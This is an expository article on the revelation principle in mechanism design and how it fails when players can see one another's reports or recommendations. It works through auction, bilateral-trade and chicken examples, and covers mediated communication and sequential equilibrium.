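# The revelation principle and its limits when the designer cannot control what players observe

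## The revelation principle and the terms it needs

The revelation principle is a theorem of mechanism design, the branch of game theory about choosing rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. The theorem is that if a designer can bring about an outcome in an equilibrium of some game, she can also bring it about by asking everyone to report privately what they know, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. Economists have relied on it since the 1970s to study auctions, regulation, taxation and voting.

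### A sale to two bidders

Suppose a seller has one painting and two bidders. Each bidder knows what the painting is worth to her, a number between 0 and 100. That number is her type, the general word for a player's private information. Write θᵢ for the type of player i, θ for the list of all types, and θ₋ᵢ for the list without player i's. The seller and the rival bidder know only that every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely and that one bidder's value carries no information about the other's. Such a distribution over types is a common prior if all the players and the designer know it, and know that the others know it. This is a strong assumption. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, suggested that one way it might come to hold is for the planner to publish historical frequencies.

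A player's type can include her tastes and what she knows about quality. One bidder for a painting may not know how much the other enjoys looking at it, or whether the other has found out that it is a copy. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, distinguished the two because learning a rival's taste gives a bidder no reason to revise her own valuation, whereas learning what a rival knows about quality does. Economists call values private when only tastes differ, and interdependent otherwise. To cover both cases, we write player i's payoff from an outcome x as uᵢ(x, θ), where θ is the list of all players' types.

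A mechanism is the game the designer sets up. It specifies the moves, their order, who sees what, and the outcome of each play. For example, in a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) uses the example of the Japanese auction, in which the price rises in small steps and the auctioneer asks at each step who is still interested, until at most one bidder is left.

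A game tree is a diagram of all the ways a game can go. Each point where a player moves branches into her available moves, and each path ends in an outcome. An information set is a group of points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A tree of the first-price auction has to put one bidder first, say bidder 1. Bidder 2 then moves at one of many points, one for each bid that bidder 1 could have made, but all these points lie in a single information set, so her bid cannot depend on bidder 1's. In this theory, moves are simultaneous if each player moves without knowing the other's move, even if one moves earlier. If bidder 2 could see bidder 1's bid, each point would be its own information set, and the game would be different even though the possible bids and payments were the same.

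A strategy sᵢ gives player i's move at each of her information sets, for each type she might have. John Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type of every player maximises her expected payoff given the prior and the others' strategies. In the first-price auction, it is an equilibrium for each bidder to bid half her value. If bidder 2 does so, bidder 1 wins with probability 2b/100 when she bids b (up to 50). Her expected payoff at value v is then (2b/100)(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. With a value of 60, she bids 30, wins with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 18. This is her interim payoff, which is the payoff a player expects when she knows her own type but not the others'.

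When players can see earlier moves, Bayesian equilibrium allows plans that rest on threats a player would not want to carry out. Suppose bidder 1 bids openly before bidder 2, ties go to bidder 2, and bidder 2 threatens to bid 100 unless bidder 1 bids zero. Bidder 1 can then do no better than bid zero, and bidder 2 matches that bid and gets the painting for nothing. These plans form a Bayesian equilibrium only because bidder 2 never has to carry out the threat. If bidder 1 bid 30, a bidder 2 whose value is 40 would lose 60 by bidding 100 and gain 10 by matching. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes such plans. It adds a set of beliefs to each strategy and requires each player to act optimally from every one of her information sets onward, given her beliefs there. The beliefs must follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, at every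 information set the strategies reach with positive probability, but they are unrestricted elsewhere.

### Three conditions for honesty

In a direct mechanism all players report their types simultaneously and privately, and the reports fix the outcome. Let h(θ) be the outcome when the reports are θ. Nobody has to tell the truth, so the designer needs conditions under which players want to. There are three in common use, each of which must hold for every player i, all types θ and every false report r that i might make:

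- Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC): E[uᵢ(h(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(h(r, θ₋ᵢ), θ) | θᵢ]. Honesty is best on average over the others' types, if the others are honest.
- Ex-post incentive compatible (EPIC): uᵢ(h(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(r, θ₋ᵢ), θ). Honesty stays best even for a player who knows the others' types, if the others are honest.
- Dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DIC): uᵢ(h(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(r, r₋ᵢ), θ) for every list r₋ᵢ of reports by the others, true or false.

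In a direct mechanism, DIC implies EPIC because it covers every list of types the others could report, including their true ones. EPIC implies BIC because an inequality that holds for each list of types also holds on average. Neither converse holds in general. For example, an auction in which the highest reported value wins and the winner pays half of her report can be BIC but not EPIC. Suppose a bidder with value 60 wins with probability r/100 when she reports r. Her expected payoff is (r/100)(60 − r/2), which is highest when she reports truthfully (18, compared with 17.5 at r = 50 and 16 at r = 80). But if she knew that her rival's value was 40, she would report 41 and pay 20.5 instead of 30.

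EPIC and DIC differ only when values are interdependent. Suppose that the painting is worth to each bidder her own type plus half of the other's, that the higher report wins, and that the winner pays one and a half times the lower report. If the rival reports honestly, a bidder who wins gains her type minus the rival's, so she wants to win exactly when her type is higher, and honest reporting achieves that. But if a rival of type 20 reports 50, an honest bidder of type 60 pays 75 for a painting worth 70 to her. With private values, the rival's type affects a bidder only through the rival's report, so this cannot happen, and EPIC and DIC coincide in a direct mechanism. The second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, satisfies both.

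Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, with private values, a mechanism that is BIC under every possible prior is also DIC. If a player could gain by lying when the others truthfully report some particular list of types, she could also gain by lying under a prior that makes her certain of that list.

### What the principle states and what it is for

Take any mechanism, with an outcome rule g that assigns an outcome to each play, and let the strategies s be an equilibrium of it. Define a direct mechanism by

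h(θ) = g(s(θ)).

Then honest reporting is an equilibrium of h, and for every list of types it leads to the same outcome as s does in the original game. The designer carries out each player's strategy for her, so a player could gain by lying only if she could have gained by changing her strategy in the original game. An equilibrium in dominant strategies yields a DIC direct mechanism, an ex-post equilibrium an EPIC one, and a Bayesian equilibrium a BIC one.

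This construction turns the first-price auction into one in which the winner pays half her report. Brown University's notes contain a stranger case, an auction in which the winner pays twice the second-highest bid and bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy. The direct mechanism collects the bidders' reported values, halves them, and runs the auction with the results as bids. The winner then pays the second-highest reported value, so the direct mechanism is the ordinary second-price auction.

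The revelation principle is more useful in the search for a best mechanism than as a recipe for running auctions. A seller could invent auctions with any number of rounds and any kind of bid, and Myerson observed that the strategies they might call for could be unboundedly large or complex. By the revelation principle, she loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. To sell one object, she then has to choose only two functions, the probability that each bidder wins and the payment each makes. These must satisfy inequalities ensuring that the probabilities add up to at most one, every type is willing to take part, and no type gains by posing as another. After finding the best direct mechanism, the researcher can "translate back" to something more realistic, in the words of the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007).

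*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example with two traders. A seller values an object at 0 or 80, a buyer values it at 20 or 100, and all four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A natural plan is to ask both for their values and set the price halfway between them. Under this plan, a seller with value 0 expects to gain ½·10 + ½·50 = 30 if she is honest but ½·90 = 45 if she claims 80, so she will lie.

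To find the best plan that treats the two traders alike, call the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 eager, and the other two types reluctant. Let two eager traders always trade, at 50. Let q be the probability of trade between an eager and a reluctant trader, and y the eager one's gain if that trade takes place. A reluctant trader takes part only if y ≤ 20. An eager one is honest only if

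½qy + ½·50 ≥ ½q(100 − y), that is, q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

The largest q that satisfies both inequalities is 5/6, at y = 20, so at least one in six worthwhile trades between an eager and a reluctant trader must fall through. By the revelation principle, this bound holds for every form of haggling the two might adopt.

### How economists arrived at it

In 1960, Leonid Hurwicz described mechanisms as systems for exchanging messages. In 1972, he took account of participants' self-interest and called a mechanism incentive compatible if honesty was a dominant strategy. He proved that in a standard exchange economy, no such mechanism can always reach an efficient allocation while leaving nobody worse off for taking part. Allan Gibbard stated the first version of the revelation principle, for dominant strategies, in a 1973 paper on the manipulation of voting.

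The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize for Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, credits several researchers with independently finding the version for Bayesian equilibrium: Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin; Milton Harris and Robert Townsend; Bengt Holmström; Myerson; and Robert Rosenthal. Publication dates are a poor guide to who was first. Myerson's article appeared in 1979, but he had already circulated it as a discussion paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977). His 1981 auction paper made the principle a practical tool, and his papers of 1982 and 1986 extended it to games with hidden actions and with several stages.

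### One good equilibrium, and possibly others

The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but not that it is the only one or that the players will settle on it. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, yet the auction has another equilibrium in which bidder 1 always reports 100 and bidder 2 always reports 0. Neither can gain by changing her report, since bidder 1 already gets the painting for nothing and bidder 2 could win it only at a price of 100. The seller earns nothing, and the painting goes to bidder 1 even when bidder 2 values it more.

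Dasgupta and colleagues distinguished implementation from truthful implementation. A mechanism implements a rule if it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium leads to an outcome the rule allows. A direct mechanism implements the rule truthfully if honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to an allowed outcome. An indirect game can implement a rule that its direct counterpart implements only truthfully. They constructed a game whose dominant-strategy equilibria all lead to allowed outcomes, but whose direct counterpart also has a dishonest dominant-strategy equilibrium that leads to a forbidden one. Their example depends on players being indifferent between some outcomes, and for dominant strategies the problem disappears when every player ranks all outcomes strictly.

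This problem is harder to eliminate for Bayesian equilibrium. In *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, Hammond (1989) complained that readers often mistake the principle for a sufficient condition when it is only a necessary one, and added that the honest equilibrium is not always the most plausible. He cited work by Joel Demski and David Sappington in which two agents who know about each other can move together to a dishonest equilibrium that both prefer. Maskin had by then founded a separate theory of mechanisms in which every equilibrium gives a desired outcome. His central condition, from 1977, is that an outcome chosen in one situation must also be chosen in any other, unless someone now ranks it below an alternative they previously ranked no higher.

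In all these results, even those on good equilibria, the designer chooses the whole game tree, including its information sets. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, trace the revelation principle to this control and study designers who lack it. Their opening example is again a sale to two bidders, by first-price auction, but bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid before making her own. If bidder 1 has a value of 60 and bids 30, as she would in the sealed auction, a bidder 2 with a value of 40 can bid 31 and win the painting. The rules for bids and payments are the same as in the sealed auction. What can a designer still achieve, and which of the theorems can she still use, when she does not decide who sees each move?

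## Where the proof relies on private reports

In the proof of the revelation principle, the designer carries out the players' strategies for them, so a player can gain by lying to the designer only if she could have gained by changing her strategy in the original game. This inference holds if she knows no more when she reports than she knew in the original game, but it can fail if she has seen the other players' reports.

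### The simulation step by step

The proof has five steps and applies to any game with outcome rule g and an equilibrium s, in which type θᵢ of player i follows the strategy sᵢ(θᵢ).

1. Every player privately reports a type. Given the list of reports r, the designer plays the original game through on paper, using the strategy sⱼ(rⱼ) for each player j, and imposes the outcome g(s(r)).
2. If everyone is honest, the outcome is g(s(θ)), the same as in the original game.
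3. Suppose that player i alone lies and reports r instead of θᵢ. The outcome is now g(sᵢ(r), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)).
4. In the original game, she could have brought about this same outcome by behaving as type r does. Since s is an equilibrium, that would not have paid: E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(r), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ].
5. Writing h(θ) for g(s(θ)) turns this inequality into the BIC condition, so honesty is an equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

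In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy". He mentions disobedience because his version also covers players who choose their own actions after a mediator advises them privately.

The proof uses secrecy at step 4, where it assumes that the lie r is a single report chosen by a player who knows only her own type. If player i sees the other reports first, she can instead follow a rule ρ that picks a report ρ(θ₋ᵢ) for each list θ₋ᵢ of types the others might honestly report. To do the same in the original game, she would have to behave as type ρ(θ₋ᵢ) does, and she has no such strategy if she does not know θ₋ᵢ there. The equilibrium inequality compares sᵢ(θᵢ) only with strategies available to her in that game, so it does not rule out a gain from ρ. For honesty to remain optimal when she sees every other report, it must be best against each list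 of reports separately. This is the EPIC condition, and the proof establishes only BIC.

For example, in the direct version of the first-price auction, a bidder with value 60 who sees a rival report 40 will claim 41. The matching plan in the sealed auction would be to bid slightly more than half the rival's value, but a bidder who does not know that value cannot do this.

The proof also uses secrecy in step 3, which holds the other players' reports fixed while player i lies. If the others can see her report, they may choose their own in response. The designer simulates any reactions to her moves in the original game, because they were part of the others' strategies, but not reactions to a leaked report. A player may therefore want to distort her report because others can see it, even if she sees nothing herself.

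The proof still works if a player knows less in the direct mechanism than she did in the original game. In the Japanese auction, a bidder sees which rivals have dropped out before she decides whether to continue. In the direct version, she reports once, without first seeing anything her rivals do. Every lie she can tell there corresponds to a strategy she had in the original auction, but many of her original strategies are no longer available. This is why the standard theory can assume private reports without making the designer worse off, provided that the designer can keep them private. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer 2026) builds this privacy into its definition of the game, in which each agent learns the rules and his own type, and then all agents send their messages simultaneously.

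In practice, someone has to keep the reports secret. *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2008) compares two ways of running a second-price auction with sealed envelopes. In the first, a mediator opens the envelopes alone and announces the winner and the price. The losing bidders keep their bids secret from one another, but a winner who bid $1,000 and hears a price of $999 cannot tell whether anyone really bid $999. A bidder who distrusts the mediator will therefore bid less than her value. In the second, the mediator opens all the envelopes in public, so everyone can check the result but also sees every bid.

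If bidders trust the mediator and care only about the painting and the price, the simulation proof works equally well for both arrangements, because the mediator opens nothing until every bid is in and step 4 requires secrecy only until then. The proof fails if a bidder can read another's bid before submitting her own. Izmalkov and colleagues add that some bidders value privacy for its own sake and will shade their bids if they expect the mediator to publish them. This is a separate problem because it arises even when nobody can act on what she learns.

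### Myerson's two traders when one can look

In Myerson's trading example, the eager types are the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100, and all four combinations of types are equally likely. The best plan that treats the two sides alike is this:

| | Buyer reports 20 | Buyer reports 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller reports 0** | trade with probability 5/6, at 20 | trade for certain, at 50 |
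| **Seller reports 80** | no trade | trade with probability 5/6, at 80 |

With honest reports, the expected gains from trade are ¼·100 + ¼·(5/6)·20 + ¼·(5/6)·20 = 33.33. The gains would be 35 if every worthwhile trade took place, but no mechanism can exceed 33.33 without outside money.

An eager seller is only just willing to be honest. Claiming 80 loses him a sale worth (5/6)·20 = 16.67 if the buyer is reluctant. If the buyer is eager, he gets (5/6)·80 = 66.67 instead of 50, a gain of 16.67. Because he does not know which buyer he faces and both are equally likely, the gain and the loss cancel.

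Myerson notes in a footnote to the lecture that this depends on the traders speaking to the mediator separately. If an eager seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported 100, he will claim 80, because (5/6)·80 exceeds 50. He can now lie only when he gains from it, which is the rule ρ that the simulation proof leaves out.

The footnote does not give the remaining figures for this example. They are original calculations from Myerson's numbers, not published results, and readers can check them against the table.

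Suppose first that the seller can see the buyer's report and the buyer, not suspecting this, stays honest. An eager seller claims 80 whenever she reports 100, so two eager traders now trade with probability 5/6 instead of always. The expected gains fall to ¼·(5/6)·(100 + 20 + 20) = 29.17. The eager seller's expected payoff rises from 33.33 to 41.67, and an eager buyer's falls from 33.33 to 16.67.

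This is not an equilibrium, because the buyer is mistaken about the game she is playing. If she knows that the seller can look, she compares two reports:

- If she reports 100, a seller of either type claims 80. She trades with probability 5/6 at a price of 80, for an expected payoff of (5/6)·20 = 16.67.
- If she reports 20, an eager seller admits to 0, since he would otherwise lose the sale. She gets ½·(5/6)·80 = 33.33.

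An eager buyer therefore pretends to be reluctant, so the seller always sees a report of 20. They trade only if the seller is eager, and then with probability 5/6 at a price of 20. The expected gains from trade are ¼·(5/6)·(100 + 20) = 25, a quarter less than with private reports.

The seller bears all of this loss. An eager buyer still expects 33.33, but an eager seller now expects (5/6)·20 = 16.67, half of what he expected when he could see nothing. Looking at the report helps the seller if he does it in secret but hurts him if he is known to do it, so he would want to prove that he had not seen it if he could.

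Even a small chance of a leak is enough to make an eager buyer lie here. With private reports, she expects 33.33 whether she lies or tells the truth, and a seller who looks at her report can hurt her only if she has told the truth. If she thinks there is any chance that he will look, and expects him to be honest when he doesn't, she will claim 20. The designer could give her a strict reason to be honest by lowering the probability of 5/6. But an eager seller who sees a report of 100 would still lie unless the designer lowered the probability to 5/8, where (5/8)·80 = 50.

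### Plans that survive a look

A plan with 5/8 in place of 5/6 works whichever trader can see the other's report. An eager seller who sees a report of 100 gets 50 whether he reports honestly or claims 80, and an eager buyer who sees a report of 0 likewise gets 50 whether she reports honestly or lies. Since values are private, honesty is a dominant strategy. The expected gains from trade are ¼·(100 + (5/8)·20 + (5/8)·20) = 31.25.

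Could another simultaneous direct mechanism do better? Suppose that money moves only with trade, that no honest trader trades at a loss, and that two eager traders always trade, at a price p. Let q₁ be the probability of trade if only the seller is eager, and q₂ the probability if only the buyer is. A reluctant buyer pays at most 20 and a reluctant seller accepts no less than 80. Lies are least tempting when the prices are exactly these, and honesty then survives a look from either side if

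p ≥ 80q₂ for an eager seller who sees a report of 100, and

100 − p ≥ 80q₁ for an eager buyer who sees a report of 0.

Adding the two conditions gives 100 ≥ 80(q₁ + q₂), so q₁ + q₂ is at most 5/4 and the expected gains are at most ¼·(100 + 20·5/4) = 31.25. Both conditions would be harder to meet if two eager traders did not always trade. A fixed price of 20, which each trader can take or leave, corresponds to q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0 and yields 30, which is more than Myerson's plan yields when the seller is known to look.

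Now the traders speak publicly and in turn, with the seller first. If he reports 0, he sells at 20 for sure, since both types of buyer will pay that. If he reports 80, the buyer says whether she will pay 80, and if she agrees, they trade with probability ½. An eager seller gets 20 by being honest and would get ½·½·80 = 20 by claiming 80, because the buyer is eager half the time and the trade then goes through half the time. He is therefore willing to be honest, and a probability slightly below ½ would make him strictly prefer it. A reluctant seller would lose 60 by reporting 0, and the buyer has no reason to misstate her value when her turn comes.

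The expected gains from trade are ¼·(100 + 20 + ½·20) = 32.5. This is more than any of the simultaneous plans above can guarantee, and a different game might achieve more. This mechanism favours the buyer, who gets 22.5 of the 32.5 on average. A public coin toss to decide who speaks first would give each trader an expected gain of 16.25 before they learn their types, compared with 16.67 in Myerson's private plan.

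Having the seller speak first improves on the simultaneous plans because he does not yet know the buyer's report. One of the simultaneous plans that reach 31.25 has almost the same rules: an eager seller always sells at 20, and a reluctant one sells to an eager buyer at 80 with probability q₂ = ¼. In that plan q₂ cannot be higher than ¼, because a seller who has seen a report of 100 compares 20 with 80q₂. A seller who speaks first has seen nothing and compares 20 with ½·80q₂, so q₂ can be ½. Häfner and colleagues observe that public sequential mechanisms, in which one player moves at a time and everyone sees every move, are automatically robust to leaks. Since players never choose at the same moment, none of them can see another's choice early.

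Suppose the designer applies the revelation principle to this mechanism in the usual way, asking both traders to report simultaneously and imposing the outcome that the two reports would have led to. As long as the reports stay private, honesty is an equilibrium, as the theorem implies. But a seller with value 0 who sees that the buyer has reported 100 can claim 80 and expect ½·80 = 40 instead of 20. Making the reports simultaneous creates this opportunity, since the seller moves before the buyer in the sequential mechanism.

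The sequential mechanism has an advantage only if the designer does not know who can look. Suppose she knows that only the seller can. The buyer's "simultaneous" report is then in effect a first move, so the designer can use the mirror image of the sequential mechanism. A buyer who reports 100 always gets the object and pays 80. A buyer who reports 20 gets it for 20 with probability ½ if the seller reports 0. An eager buyer expects 20 from either report, the seller gains nothing from what he sees, and the expected gains are again 32.5. But this mechanism fails if it is the buyer who can look, because an eager buyer who sees that the seller has reported 0 would claim 20 and expect ½·80 = 40, instead of 20 from reporting honestly.

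Häfner and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty within a single game. Two players, with two types each, can either report simultaneously or take another branch, in which player 1 commits to a report before player 2 makes hers. If neither player can look at the other's report, or only player 2 can, they report simultaneously and honestly. If player 1 can look, one of her types would lie after seeing a certain report, so the players take the branch on which she goes first. They can therefore reach the intended outcomes in every case if both players know who can look. But no single way of playing works in every case. Simultaneous reporting fails when player 1 can look, and the other branch fails when neither player can, because player 2 then gains by refusing to take it.

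### A broken equilibrium and an incomplete search

Leaks cause two kinds of failure in the trading example. First, they break the honest equilibrium of Myerson's plan, which is a fault in one mechanism, and the designer can choose another. Second, they make it unsafe to search only among simultaneous direct mechanisms. The best of these that keeps traders honest even when either can see the other's report yields 31.25, while a sequential mechanism yields 32.5.

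When leaks break an equilibrium, a search limited to direct mechanisms may still find the best outcome. A sealed first-price auction for a single object can fail when bids leak, but the seller can earn just as much from an auction in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Myerson's own example becomes easy if ownership is reversed, so that the seller values the object at 20 or 100 and the buyer values it at 0 or 80. Trade is then worthwhile only when the seller's value is 20 and the buyer's is 80. Myerson points out that a mediator can propose a price of 50 and let them trade if both accept. A trader who sees the other's answer has no reason to change his own, so a direct mechanism captures every possible gain from trade, with or without leaks.

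The revelation principle still holds when there is a known leak, because the leaky game is a game with its own information sets and the principle applies to its equilibria. When the seller is known to see the buyer's report, Myerson's plan leads to trade at 20 with probability 5/6 if the seller is eager, and to no trade otherwise. A private direct mechanism could produce the same result by asking the seller for his value and ignoring the buyer's report. The private benchmark of 33.33 is therefore still an upper limit on what any leaky game can achieve here.

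The designer can no longer be sure that she can reach that limit, or that the best feasible mechanism is one with simultaneous reports. Having the traders report in turn helps in the trading example, and having players reveal their types gradually over several moves helps in some other problems.

The principle can also fail for reasons unrelated to what players observe. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) studies a designer who cannot promise not to use what she learns from the reports, and *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2021) studies players for whom some lies are costly or impossible. Whitmeyer proves that, even with fully private messages, the designer can rely on the principle in every environment only if she assumes that the players will choose the equilibrium she likes best when there are several.

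## Mediators, private recommendations and messages that leak

In an auction, the designer imposes the outcome once she has the reports, but in many other settings she can only advise. The owner of a firm, for example, can suggest how hard each manager should work, but the managers decide. A wider version of the revelation principle covers such games. The designer acts through a mediator who collects private reports and sends private recommendations, so recommendations can leak as well as reports.

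### Honesty and obedience

Myerson proved this version in 1982. It covers any game in which players have private types, choose their own actions, and can communicate beforehand in any way, over any number of rounds. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium of the game with communication. Each player privately reports her type to the mediator. He then draws a list of actions, one for each player, with probabilities that depend on the reports, and privately recommends to each player her own action.

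Let μ(a | r) be the probability that the mediator draws the list of actions a when the reports are r. Players are willing to be honest and obedient if

E[Σₐ μ(a | θ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[Σₐ μ(a | r, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ) | θᵢ]

for every player i, every type θᵢ, every report r that she might make, and every rule δ by which she might replace the recommended action aᵢ with another. The condition covers lying, disobeying, and lying with a plan to disobey. A μ that satisfies it is a communication equilibrium. When players have no private types, only obedience is at stake, and μ is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. All these conditions are linear in μ, which makes the best communication equilibrium easy to compute.

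In 1986, Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the analysis to games with several stages. At each stage, the players report what they have just learned and done, and the mediator recommends only the next action. Forges proved that the principle holds for Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best against the others' plans. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain the proof with a thought experiment. Each player has a personal mediator, whom she controls. It communicates with everyone else for her and then advises her. She has no reason to deceive it, because it already does what she wants. If the personal mediators are then merged with the central mediator, and each one's behaviour is fixed at its equilibrium strategy, the player has fewer ways to deviate, so honesty and obedience remain optimal.

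This proof adds recommendations to the simulation proof, and it requires the designer to control more. Players must communicate only with the mediator, and each must see only the messages meant for her. The mediator must also stick to his plan, so the theory assumes that he does not care about the outcome. The proof relies on the secrecy of recommendations when it defines the rule δ, whose only input is player i's own recommendation. A player who sees someone else's recommendation can make her action depend on both.

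### Private and public recommendations in the game of chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without communication, the game has three equilibria. In two, one player yields and the other dares. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

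Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately recommends to each player her action in that cell. A player advised to dare knows that the other will yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A player advised to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding gives her ½·6 + ½·2 = 4 and daring gives her ½·7 = 3.5, so she obeys too. Each player's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

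If the players can see both recommendations, the plan fails whenever both are told to yield, because each could then get 7 instead of 6 by daring. More generally, after a public announcement the players have the same information, so they must play one of the game's three equilibria. A mediator who speaks publicly can only choose among these at random. No such lottery gives both players more than 4.67, and a coin toss between the two lopsided equilibria gives them 4.5 each.

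A leak in one direction is enough to lose the advantage of private messages. Suppose player 2 sees both recommendations and player 1 sees only her own. When both are told to yield, he dares. She still obeys even if she knows about the leak, because a recommendation to yield now means that he will certainly dare, and yielding gives her 2 instead of 0. Her expected payoff is (2 + 2 + 7)/3 = 3.67 and his is (7 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.33. Player 2 gains from being known to see both recommendations, unlike the seller in Myerson's trading example, who does not gain from being known to look.

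The same reasoning applies to any two-player game without private types. Player 2 knows player 1's message, so he knows the probability that she will take each action. He chooses a best reply to that, whatever his own message, and she chooses a best reply to what she expects of him. So after each message to player 1, they play an equilibrium of the original game, as if that message had been public.

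The players must also be unable to prove to each other what the mediator recommended. A player told to dare loses nothing by showing her recommendation. But if all such players showed theirs, a player who showed nothing would reveal that she had been told to yield.

The mediator's own words can be public if the players' messages to him stay private. Lehrer and Sorin (1997) show this in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, using a game of chicken with slightly different payoffs from the one above. Under their scheme, the outcome in which both players yield has probability ½, and each outcome in which only one yields has probability ¼. In the game above, these probabilities would give each player 5.25, the most that any plan treating the two alike can achieve, and a player told to yield would be indifferent between yielding and not yielding.

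Each player secretly picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and sends it to a machine, which publicly announces a or b according to this table:

| | Player 2 sends 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 sends 1** | a | a | a | b |
| **2** | a | a | b | a |
| **3** | a | b | b | b |
| **4** | b | a | b | b |

A player who sent 1 or 2 yields on a and dares on b. A player who sent 3 or 4 does the opposite. Every row and every column contains two cells in which both players yield, one in which only player 1 yields, and one in which only player 2 yields, so neither player can change the odds by choosing a particular number. If both send 1, the machine announces a and both yield, but neither can tell that the other will. If player 2 saw player 1's number, he could work out that she would yield, and he would dare. Lehrer and Sorin proved that such a scheme exists for every correlated or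 communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers.

Players with private channels to one another may not need a mediator. Gerardi (2002) proved in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that five or more players can reach every communication equilibrium by talking among themselves, provided that the game's parameters are rational numbers and every combination of types is possible. In his scheme, three players send the same message to a fourth, who follows the majority, so no single liar can mislead her.

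### A failure even when every message is private

Nash equilibrium places few restrictions on what players do after something unexpected happens. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium adds some, and its versions differ in what they let players believe at such moments. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, derives the permissible beliefs by supposing that every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability. Bayes' rule then determines beliefs everywhere in the game. The permissible beliefs are the limits of these beliefs as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

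Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the revelation principle fails for sequential equilibrium, even when the designer controls every message. Their example has two players and a mediator who also acts:

1. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and then privately sees the result of a fair coin toss, n or p.
2. The mediator chooses A or B.
3. The mediator and player 2 learn whether the mediator's choice matched player 1's, and player 2 decides whether to punish her.

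Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if player 2 punishes her, and loses 3 if she chooses C. Player 2 loses 1 if he punishes her, unless she chose C and the coin came up p, in which case he loses nothing.

The designer wants the mediator to match player 1, with A and B equally likely and no punishment. The mediator could recommend A or B to player 1 at random, choose the same letter himself, and recommend that player 2 punish if the choices differ. If player 1 disobeys, she gains 1 from the mismatch, so only a punishment that is certain deters her. This plan is a Nash equilibrium because player 2 never has to punish in equilibrium. It is a sequential equilibrium only if player 2 is willing to punish after a mismatch, which requires him to be certain that player 1 chose C and the coin came up p.

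Player 2 cannot be certain of this if honest players always obey. The mediator can then never recommend C, even by mistake, because player 1 would always do better with another action. So if she did choose C, she must have disobeyed a recommendation of A or B. She will then report whatever makes punishment least likely, whether the coin came up n or p. Player 2 therefore learns nothing about the coin from a recommendation to punish, so he gives p a probability of at most ½ and refuses to punish.

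An extra message to player 1 solves the problem. With a small probability 1/k, the mediator mistakenly gives her a "free pass", a promise that he will almost surely ignore her report. She then has no reason to lie about what she does next. With probability 1/k she mistakenly chooses C, and she reports this and the coin honestly. If she reports C and p, the mediator mistakenly acts on her report with probability 1/k and recommends punishment. The probability that all three mistakes occur and the coin comes up p is ½·1/k³. Sugaya and Wolitzky set the probability of each ordinary act of disobedience, after a recommendation of A or B, at 1/k⁴. There are two ways to disobey, so the odds are about k to 4 that a recommendation to punish came from the free pass. For k = 100, player 2 is about 97 per cent sure that player 1 chose C and the coin came up p, including the few cases without a free pass.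 As k grows and the mistakes vanish, he becomes certain of this and is willing to punish.

In the limit, the mediator never issues a free pass, but he must be able to issue one privately. If player 2 saw that player 1's message was A, he would know she had no free pass and would refuse to punish her.

In this example, a recommendation of C could serve as the free pass, since player 1 would never follow it. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore constructed a larger game in which the mediator sometimes needs a recommendation of C to be followed. In that game, no plan can reach the outcome using only type reports and recommended actions, even if it lets players disobey.

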